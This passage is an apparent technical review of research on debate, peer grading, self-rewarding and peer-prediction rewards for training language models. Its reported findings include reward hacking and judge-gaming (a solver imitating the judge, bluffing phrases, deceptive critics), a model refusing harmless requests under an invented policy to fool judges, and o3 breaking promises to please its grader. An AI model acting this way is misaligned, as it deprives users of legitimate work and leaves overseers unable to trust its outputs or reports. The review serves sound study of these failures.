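Arcadia Alignment's result seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, in which debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic. Three differences between the studies could explain this.

The most important difference between the studies is how strongly each one optimized the solver. Best-of-n selection can only choose among answers the model already gives to each question. Reinforcement learning can find a rare trick and reward it until the model uses it on every problem. DeepMind's single player learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, which a sample of 50 untrained solutions would be unlikely to contain. A frozen critic may handle ordinary mistakes well enough and still fail against a solver that has had thousands of attempts to get around it.

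Arcadia Alignment's ordinary critic was also stronger than its name suggests, because each solution's score was an average over its critiques, so a single misleading critique had little influence. A follow-up analysis found that this averaging had a large effect on accuracy, while selecting the most damaging critiques had little effect except in programming debates with a rebuttal. In the DeepMind training, each solution received only one critique.

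Finally, the critics may have differed in ability relative to their judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was clearly stronger than its judge. DeepMind's initial model was slightly worse at the problems than its judge, and the paper does not report how good the frozen critics were.

The two results are therefore compatible, but both come from small or preliminary experiments. A better test would train some solvers against a capable frozen critic and others against a critic that learns, with equally long training and the same number of critiques per solution.

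### When a critic helps a weak judge

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is mainly about the critic's ability relative to the judge's. The experiments involved no training and measured only how well a judge could label a stronger model's answers. The critic was free to agree with the solver.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for a verdict is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and R is the share of solutions that belong in that category that the judge identifies. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

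| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Solver defends its answer | Answer and one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 |
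| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairs as successes because debate did better than letting the solver defend its answer. For training, the more relevant comparison is with a judge that sees only the answer, as in ordinary RLAIF, and debate clearly did better than that in four pairs. The gpt-oss judge did slightly better on mathematics without any critique, and the solver's defence had made that judge worse. Further rounds of rebuttal changed little for the stronger pairs.

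The team's earlier paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, covers the logic and code pairs. Besides the critic's advantage in spotting errors, it adds a second condition, that the judge must check the critic's objections instead of summarising them. On code, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at spotting errors, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of reviewed cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. The three successful judges did so in at least 78% of cases in every format.

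These rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't measure how carefully a judge works when the critic misleads it. The larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (R in the formula above) of 0.875 when the critic was right, but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop arises because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often just approves the critic's conclusion.

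Julian Michael, a co-author of the 2024 training study, objected that a critic that is allowed to agree is part of a more elaborate grader rather than an opponent. His objection limits what the results imply for training. An honest critic that knows more than the judge is useful almost by definition, but the problem in the Qwen3-30B experiment was that training made the critic dishonest.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

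Prover-estimator debate is designed to prevent the obfuscated arguments described in the previous section. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check directly. According to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the protocol, the protocol rewards honesty at equilibrium even if both players have similar computing resources. The theory assumes that arguments do not depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities.

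In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the protocol with reinforcement learning on reading-comprehension questions. The two players, a prover and an estimator, started from the same small Llama model but had separate weights, and a commercial model checked the final claims. The estimator's reward was −(y − p)², where p is the probability it gave a claim and y is the claim's truth value, 0 or 1. Always answering 0.5 earns −0.25, and a confident correct answer earns close to 0. The prover's reward encouraged it to expose the estimator's errors and reach the right final answer.

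Neither player learned reliably. The one-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did not perform clearly better. In a sample debate after training, the smaller claims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each a probability near 0.5.

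Guan and Hou interpret this as a structural mismatch, in which an equilibrium can reward honesty even though gradient-based training cannot find it. This is possible, but their experiment gives it little support. The prover was updated only once every five rounds, or about 20 times in a 100-round run, and stayed very close to its starting model. It changed too little to show what behavior the incentives would eventually produce. The experiment does show that the protocol needs models that can break a claim into relevant parts before training starts, which these models could not do.

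### Human judges and model judges

Carro and colleagues compared how people and language models judge the same kind of debate. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, such as mirror life, and another copy defended a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words. Each judge chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate. The researchers balanced the human groups so that about half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

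| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people after debate and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was Gemma's decline. The other changes in the table were not.

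The title of the paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, refers to these changes, not to final accuracy. All the commercial models finished with much higher accuracy than people did. They probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had little room to improve. People in the debate condition started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Some of their gain could come from people who gave up a false belief and then guessed, although that alone would not raise the group's accuracy above 50%.

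To make the models more like people with a mistaken belief, the researchers also instructed each model to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. It did not help Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy when told to hold the false belief fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after. Model judges can therefore benefit from debate, but the benefit varies greatly by model.

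Using several judges improved accuracy more for people than for models. When human judges' votes were weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. No form of voting produced a significant gain for models. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view. Discussion helped only when the panel had seven judges from a mix of models with different assigned personas, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Adding copies of the same judge therefore does little to correct its errors.

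### What a judge must be able to do

These experiments do not show a single minimum score that a judge needs to be useful. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, yet one critique improved its verdicts considerably. The gpt-oss-20B judge could solve 59% of the programming problems but did not benefit. The tasks differ in difficulty, but a judge can evidently benefit from a critic without being able to solve the problem itself, provided it can check a specific objection, such as one cell of a grid or a program's output for one input, and actually checks it.

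A critic also cannot add much if the judge already recognises errors as well as the critic does. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large, though they did not vary the gap directly. A developer can measure both conditions before training, using a sample of problems with known answers.

Passing that test is not enough, because the debaters in it have not yet learned what persuades the judge. During training, both debaters look for ways to influence the judge, and it must keep accepting correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. Developers should therefore track the two acceptance rates separately.

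Giving solver and critic the same weights does not balance the game if the critic is always rewarded when the solver's answer is rejected and also speaks last. The remedies proposed after the Qwen3-30B experiment were to penalise critiques that the solver can show to be baseless, or to have both players make their final statements at the same time. Neither has been tested in that setup, and DeepMind's word limits address only the length of the attack. An even win rate is not enough to show that the game is balanced, since a judge that decided every debate by coin toss would also produce one.

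## Models that score each other's answers

In the debate experiments, the judge did not compete, but models of equal strength can also judge each other. Each model answers the same question and grades the answers, and the average grade becomes the reward. Without an external check, the only standard for grading is what the models have already learned about good answers.

### Panel of Peers

Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025) built such a loop in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* and named it Panel of Peers. Their panel has three models that answer questions about images. The models share a vision component and the same training data, but each builds on a different language model: Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B or Llama3-8B. A round runs as follows:

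1. Each model writes 15 answers to the same question, which gives 45 answers.
2. Every model marks every answer, including its own, from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, coherence and complexity.
3. The system adds up each model's five marks, divides by 25 and averages the result over the panel. An answer with totals of 25, 24 and 23 scores 0.96.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a training pair. The system drops the pair if the better answer scores below 0.85 or the gap is smaller than 0.75.
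5. All three models train on the pairs to make the better answer more likely than the worse one.

No score can fall below 0.2, so a minimum gap of 0.75 leaves only pairs with one score near each end of the scale. Each round produced about 300,000 training pairs from a million images. The table gives average scores on 15 benchmarks.

| Language model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
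|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.7 | 54.3 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 48.0 | 53.1 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 48.7 | 55.6 | 57.3 | 58.2 |

The average gain across the panel was 6.2 points in the first round, 2.0 in the second and 0.8 in the third. Hernandez and colleagues report a plateau after that.

The gains are large for models that were given no correct answers during the loop. However, roughly half of the Vicuna model's total gain came from four benchmarks whose training sets were part of the data. Although the answers to those training questions were withheld, the model still practised on the same kind of question as those in the benchmarks.

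The most informative comparison was with ordinary fine-tuning on 900,000 of the data set's own answers, which brought the Vicuna model to 54.0, about three points below the panel's result. The researchers describe those answers as short and noisy, so the comparison doesn't show that peer grading would beat fine-tuning on high-quality answers.

The plateau may occur because the models have learned what they can from each other. In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues added a fourth model with little training in reading text in images, and it picked up the skill from the others. The panel also did better when all its members wrote answers than when one model wrote all 15 and the panel chose among them. Both results suggest that much of the gain comes from models passing on skills that the others lack.

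### The case for peers as judges

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it. For example, finding the factors of 221 takes some searching, but checking that they are 13 and 17 takes one multiplication. A model may therefore be able to grade answers that it could not reliably write.

Even a poor check is useful. Take a model that answers half of its questions correctly, and a peer that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Among the accepted answers, the share of correct ones is

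0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73%.

If three such peers make independent errors and all must accept an answer, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises to 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.3³) ≈ 95%. If they always make the same errors, it stays at 73%. A panel therefore helps more when its members make different mistakes.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, measured how well models' pooled judgements match human ones. Three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models each ranked all six models' anonymous answers to a set of questions. The researchers combined the rankings by choosing the order that disagreed with the fewest pairwise judgements. They compared this order with the models' positions on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers.

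For the median question in a general test, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.571 for the pooled ranking and 0.371 for the best single judge. The mean correlations were lower, at 0.367 and 0.313, and showed a smaller advantage for pooling. The human ranking was the same for every question, so a judge that correctly marked down a strong model's bad answer would get a lower correlation. When the researchers averaged the pooled rankings over a whole test of school mathematics, the correlation was 0.941, the highest of any test.

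### Self-preference

Models tend to overrate their own answers. Gao and colleagues found that in 16 of 18 comparisons, a model ranked its own answers higher on average than the other models did. On the general test the difference averaged 0.43 places in a ranking of six, and it was largest for two Claude models that the others ranked near the bottom. The answers were anonymous, so the models may have been recognising their own style or repeating the misjudgement that led to the answer.

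A panel removes much of this bias. When the researchers excluded self-rankings from the pooled result, no model moved by more than 0.3 places. Hernandez and colleagues likewise found that excluding self-grades made little difference, which they attribute to blind grading. Another explanation is that every answer receives exactly one grade from the model that wrote it, so if all the models overrate themselves equally, every answer gains the same amount and the order does not change.

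This cancellation works only if each model favours only its own answers. If the whole panel prefers a certain style, every answer in that style scores higher. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. A panel of such models would train its members away from the better answer.

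### Rewarding wins over an opponent

Grades on a five-point scale are hard to keep consistent, so another group of methods rewards a model when its answer beats one from a peer or an earlier copy of itself. A separate preference model usually judges the comparison.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) defines P(y ≻ y′) as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y′. One model receives this probability as its reward, and its opponent receives P(y′ ≻ y). The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum.

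At equilibrium each player earns exactly ½. A player can always copy its opponent's strategy, and two identical players each win half the time, so a player earning less than ½ would do better by copying. Since the rewards total 1, neither player can earn more than ½ either.

As in other constant-sum games, the average reward therefore cannot show progress. In some runs for *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded each answer by the share of other answers in its GRPO group that it beat. The group's average reward could not change, so they tracked progress by comparing the model with GPT-4o. Training also took about six times as long as when each answer was graded on its own, because eight answers form 28 pairs.

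*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) turns the game into a training loop. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, and a preference model estimates each answer's win rate w against the current model. Training then moves the new model towards

log [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] = η(w − ½),

where η is a positive constant. With η = 1, an answer that wins 80% of its comparisons becomes about 1.35 times as likely, and one that wins 30% becomes about 0.82 times as likely. The new model is the opponent in the next round.

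The size of each step depends on the preference model's estimate of w, which may be wrong even when the model picks the right winner. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that these estimates are uncalibrated and adjusts them according to how similar the two answers are in meaning.

### A cycle of three answers

Comparisons can produce cycles that no single score can represent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers, A, B and C, and three equally large groups of people. The first group always prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. The table below shows the chance that a random person prefers the answer in the row to the answer in the column.

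| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A model that always gives A loses two thirds of its comparisons with a model that always gives B, which loses to one that always gives C. At equilibrium, the model gives each answer a third of the time. Every row of the table averages ½, so no opponent can expect to win more than half of its comparisons against this mixture.

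Now suppose the group that prefers B to A shrinks to 30% and the other two grow to 35% each. The equilibrium changes only slightly, to 35% A, 35% B and 30% C. A reward model that gives each answer one score would rate A just above the others, so a model trained to maximise that score would always answer A and lose 65% of its comparisons to B.

Model judges also create cycles, especially when the competitors are evenly matched. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences generally became more cyclic as the compared models got closer in performance. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were more cyclic than GPT-4-Turbo's regardless of the performance gap. According to *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), voting researchers have long found cycles among nearly equal options. The judge's verdicts therefore become less consistent when competitors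 are evenly matched, which is when the training algorithm learns most from each win or loss.

Self-play on such preferences can circle around the equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors. The convergence proof for self-play preference optimisation covers only the average of all the models produced during training, like the guarantee for fictitious play. A KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point helps because the game then has exactly one equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) adds that the penalty helps because a preference model often does badly on answers unlike those it was trained on.

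Munos and colleagues changed the opponent to a blend of the current model and the starting model. They prove that the latest model, not just the average, then approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game. The proof covers models small enough to store as a table of probabilities.

Munos and colleagues also tried the method on a text-summarising task with PaLM 2 as the judge. A model trained against a blend with a one-eighth weight on the starting model won 59% of comparisons with a model trained by plain self-play. A model trained with a one-quarter weight won only 50.4%. The advantage over plain self-play is uncertain because they present the experiment as an illustration and didn't tune the methods.

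### Models that grade themselves

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early version of this idea, had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt, grade them itself and train on pairs of its better and worse answers. Over three rounds, the model improved at both following instructions and judging answers. It overtook Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which another language model picks the winners.

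Meta-rewarding, a follow-up from the same year, also had the model evaluate its own judgements. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes this step as a way to improve the model's judging, and reports that existing self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics.

Self-rewarding also did little for image models. In Hernandez and colleagues' comparison, it improved a seven-billion-parameter model by 0.2 to 2.8 points on five benchmarks, while one round with the panel improved it by 1.1 to 9.3 points. Training with the panel used 300,000 pairs and self-rewarding used only 17,000, so the amount of data could explain part of the difference.

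Such loops stall for two likely reasons. A preference pair needs a better and a worse answer, and such pairs become harder to find as a model's answers grow more alike. The model also keeps learning from its own grading errors, much as Yu and colleagues' model learned from its own wrong labels.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) argues the opposite in theory. It proves that the method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, and that the effect of a bad starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. In this analysis, the reward for an answer is the log-probability the model assigns to it, so the theorem guarantees that the model will become more consistent with the answers it already rates as likely. This helps if its most likely answer is right, but otherwise the method has the same weakness as rewarding agreement among a model's own attempts.

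### A panel that collapsed under long training

A reward that improves a model for a few hundred steps can still ruin it later. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. Their evaluators read an answer and respond to general questions such as "Is the answer correct?". If p_jk is the probability that evaluator j gives the desired response to question k, the reward is

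r = Σ_j v_j Σ_k w_k log p_jk,

where v_j and w_k are fixed weights. With one evaluator and one question, this is just the logarithm of the probability of "Yes".

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the model as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and stayed close to that of a model trained on the true answers. A frozen copy of the model worked about as well as an evaluator that kept learning. Replacing the evaluator with other models changed the results less than replacing the model that wrote the answers. The researchers take this as support for the idea that checking is easier than solving.

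When training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and unrelated to the problems, repeating the final answer or containing phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the model itself and frozen versions of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

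A short formula shows why averaging could do one and not the other. If each of M judges has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M].

If the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging four judges reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.625σ², and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5σ². Adding judges reduces only the errors they do not share. Training makes the problem worse because it favors answers that all the judges overrate.

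Showing the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the training questions did prevent the collapse. Accuracy remained stable with answers to 10% of the questions and declined only slightly with answers to 1%.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also matter. An empty phrase that raises the evaluator's confidence from 95% to 99% adds only 0.04 to the reward. If an evaluator that knows the correct answer gives a wrong one a probability of 0.1%, the reward is −6.9, a loss more than 160 times the size of that gain. One labelled question in a hundred could then be enough to make bluffing lower the average reward. A reward without the logarithm might need more labels, but the experiment did not test this.

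### What a run of 100 steps can show

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, published in November, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report a judge that trained a model almost as well as an answer key. The judge gives the probability that an answer is correct. To make this probability reliable, the researchers average it over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect" and then apply

r = σ(1.036 · log[p/(1 − p)] − 0.556),

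where σ is the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability. This correction lowers a raw estimate of 80% to about 71%. They chose the two constants using 1,024 labelled answers by other models.

The judge's probabilities then served as rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the probabilities affected the training. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, after 100 training steps.

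| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Same base model as judge, ordinary output probabilities | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random-reward control rules out the possibility that any training at all would have raised the score. The evidence that calibration itself helps is weaker, because the judge with ordinary output probabilities produced most of the gain, and its 1.3-point deficit is within the margin of error.

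The judge did less well on harder problems. When the researchers trained the model only on problems it usually failed, its accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1% with a version of the judge's reward that gave partial credit and 75.3% with the answer key. The judge had become overconfident, giving answers an average 28% probability of being correct when only 17% were.

These results are weak evidence about models of equal strength, because the judge has about 27 billion parameters and the model has 1.7 billion. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that much of the benefit could come from a strong judge teaching a weak model. They also ran each experiment only once, and only on mathematics.

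The short run also limits the conclusion. In 100 steps, the model wrote 25,600 answers to 3,200 problems, less than one pass through the training set. The judge's average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy, which is good evidence against hacking during that period. But Rentschler and Roberts's model also looked healthy early on, so hacking could still have appeared in a longer run.

Liu and colleagues' runs show that problems can start late in training. They trained models with four to eight billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, using judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so judge and model were often close in size. They measured real quality with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model whose verdicts they had also used to train the judges.

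Every run with judges that scored answers without reasoning first led to severe reward hacking. Using a larger judge delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. When the judges reasoned before scoring and had learned from the large model's reasoning, the large model's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply.

When the researchers read the answers of one such model, they found that it had learned to deceive the large judge too. It refused harmless requests, made up a policy that forbade them and praised its own refusal. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this eight-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's o3. The deception was not apparent from the scores of either the training judge or the stronger outside judges.

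By step 700, Liu and colleagues' models had written at least 700,000 answers, about 28 times as many as in Agnihotri and Kapoor's whole run. The tasks and judges differ, so these figures do not predict when a mathematics judge would fail. But the 100-step result shows only that a calibrated judge gives a useful reward at the start of training.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which published tricks a model will learn to use against a particular judge, so that developers can screen judges for weaknesses before training. A screen based on known tricks could still miss a new one.

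### Learning to please the grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when it can tell its users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves identically to one that does the task properly whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took a saved version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

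| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In coding tests about harmless style choices, later versions also followed the grader's preference more on average, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit faulty tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

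The o3 run was general training for capability, so the experiment is not direct evidence about panels. There is still reason to expect the problem in panels, because a model that writes and grades answers with the same weights can use its own judgment to predict what a similar grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues' method could test this by giving copies of a panel member opposite beliefs about what its peers reward.

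## Peer prediction: rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Models that grade answers directly can learn to approve of bad ones. Peer prediction instead scores each respondent's answer by how much it helps predict the others' answers, so nobody has to know the truth or decide which answer is better. The idea comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules that lead self-interested people to behave as the designer wants.

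### Paying for information instead of agreement

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) considers buyers who rate a product. Paying a buyer for agreeing with the next one doesn't ensure honest ratings. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. After a bad experience, a buyer still expects a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one, so the buyer is more likely to match the next rating by reporting "good".

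Their method turns each report into a forecast of another buyer's report and pays for the accuracy of the forecast. A report of "bad" becomes a 54% forecast of "good", and a report of "good" becomes a 71% forecast. The payment is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report. A buyer who had a bad experience can expect

- 0.54 · ln 0.54 + 0.46 · ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69 for reporting "bad"
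- 0.54 · ln 0.71 + 0.46 · ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75 for reporting "good".

A buyer earns slightly more by reporting honestly if the other buyer is honest too, so honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for everybody to always report "good". Each buyer then earns ln 0.71 ≈ −0.34, more than the honest average of −0.63, and a buyer who alone switched to "bad" would earn only −0.62.

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) addresses this by rewarding mutual information, which measures how much knowing one report reduces uncertainty about another. Reports that never vary carry no information about each other, so they receive no reward. Altering a signal, for example by adding random lies or leaving out details, can never raise its mutual information with another signal, a property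 known as the data processing inequality.

Miller and colleagues' method requires the organiser to know the probabilities in advance. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, avoids this by asking each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns

log (share of respondents who gave it / share that respondents predicted).

If 40% of respondents choose answer A when everyone predicted 25%, choosing A earns ln(0.40/0.25) ≈ 0.47 and choosing the alternative, B, earns ln(0.60/0.75) ≈ −0.22. Respondents also earn more for accurate predictions. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people predict. MIT's *bayesian truth serum* page lists artistic judgements, chess and medical diagnoses among the method's applications.

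### A score for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models in January 2026. Several participants answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant (the target) was to give its answer, both with and without seeing another participant's answer (the source). The source earns

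log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 0.3 to 0.6, the source earns log 2 ≈ 0.69. If it lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, the source earns −0.69. An uninformative answer leaves the probability unchanged and earns 0. Every participant acts as source for every target, and its score for the question is the sum of what it earns.

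The participants write long answers, so the expert calculates the log-probability of a whole text. In an example about legal evidence, one participant's answer relied on a specialist in mind-reading. When the expert was shown this answer, the log-probability it gave another participant's answer fell from −309.0 to −325.4, so the first participant scored −16.4. The expert's prompt includes three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how their answers usually relate.

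The published algorithm also counts how well each answer predicts itself, a term that the proofs leave out. In the same example, self-prediction supplied 15.9 of the winner's 34.9 points, though the ranking would have been the same without it.

### What the theorems guarantee

In Qiu and colleagues' first theorem, each participant forms a personal answer and then chooses whether to report it or something else. The theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they hold the same beliefs about how the participants' answers relate to each other. Under these conditions, honest reporting by everyone is a Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff.

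The proof has two steps. First, if only one participant misreports, the expert still treats its answer as sincere and makes worse predictions on average. The expected loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is never negative. Second, if everyone follows another equilibrium, the expert adjusts to it, and the payoff is the mutual information between the reports. By the data processing inequality, this payoff cannot exceed the mutual information between the personal answers.

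To see how far this protection goes, suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and each participant independently believes the right one 80% of the time. Two participants then agree 68% of the time. An honest answer scores ln(0.68/0.5) ≈ 0.31 when the other participant agrees and ln(0.32/0.5) ≈ −0.45 when it doesn't. The average scores per target are as follows.

| Behaviour | Average score |
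|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | +0.07 |
| One participant gives an uninformative answer | 0 |
| One participant reports the opposite of what it believes | −0.21 |
| Everyone reports the opposite, and the expert has learned this | +0.07 |

A participant that lies alone earns less, but a group that always lies in the same way earns as much as an honest one, because the expert can translate the lies back. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proves the same limit for a related reward, under which truth-telling is optimal only up to a relabelling of the answers. The theorem therefore protects against one participant changing its behaviour, but not against a coordinated change by the group.

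The theorem also concerns what a model believes rather than what is true, so a sincere mistake counts as honest. With an ideal expert, two honest models earn equal averages from each other, however much one knows, because mutual information is the same in both directions. For a single pair, the theory therefore does not support the suggestion by Qiu and colleagues that better-informed answers should score higher. They reason that a strong source can help predict a weak target but not the reverse. The score can separate two honest models only through their relations with other participants or through the expert's imperfections. In practice it did favour stronger models, and with a seven-billion-parameter expert, Llama 3.1 models with 405, 70 and 8 billion parameters generally ranked in that order across 85 subjects.

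A shared prior is unrealistic for models with different training data. The second theorem replaces it with many participants and experts whose priors are independent draws from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain more than ε by lying, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The stated condition is that the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

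[16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] · log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ].

Here I₀ limits how strongly one answer can change the probability of another, L₀ limits how much priors can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. If I₀ = L₀ = 1, each can change a probability by a factor of up to about 2.7. For a question with four options, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the condition then requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. If an answer can be any text of up to 1,024 characters, as in one of the paper's examples, it requires about 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Copies of a single model also don't count as independent draws from a varied population.

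### Repairing a model that had learned to deceive

Qiu and colleagues tested the score by training a model to deceive and then trying to repair it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers and saved it after 2,000, 5,000 and 7,000 training steps. For the repair, four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from a set of 37,079, and one of the copies was told to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth the size of each participant.

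The researchers paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each question. They then trained the damaged models on 120,000 such pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the lower-scoring one. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The original model's accuracy was 50.8%.

| Deceptive training | Accuracy after damage | After 6,400 steps of repair | Share of the loss recovered |
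|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

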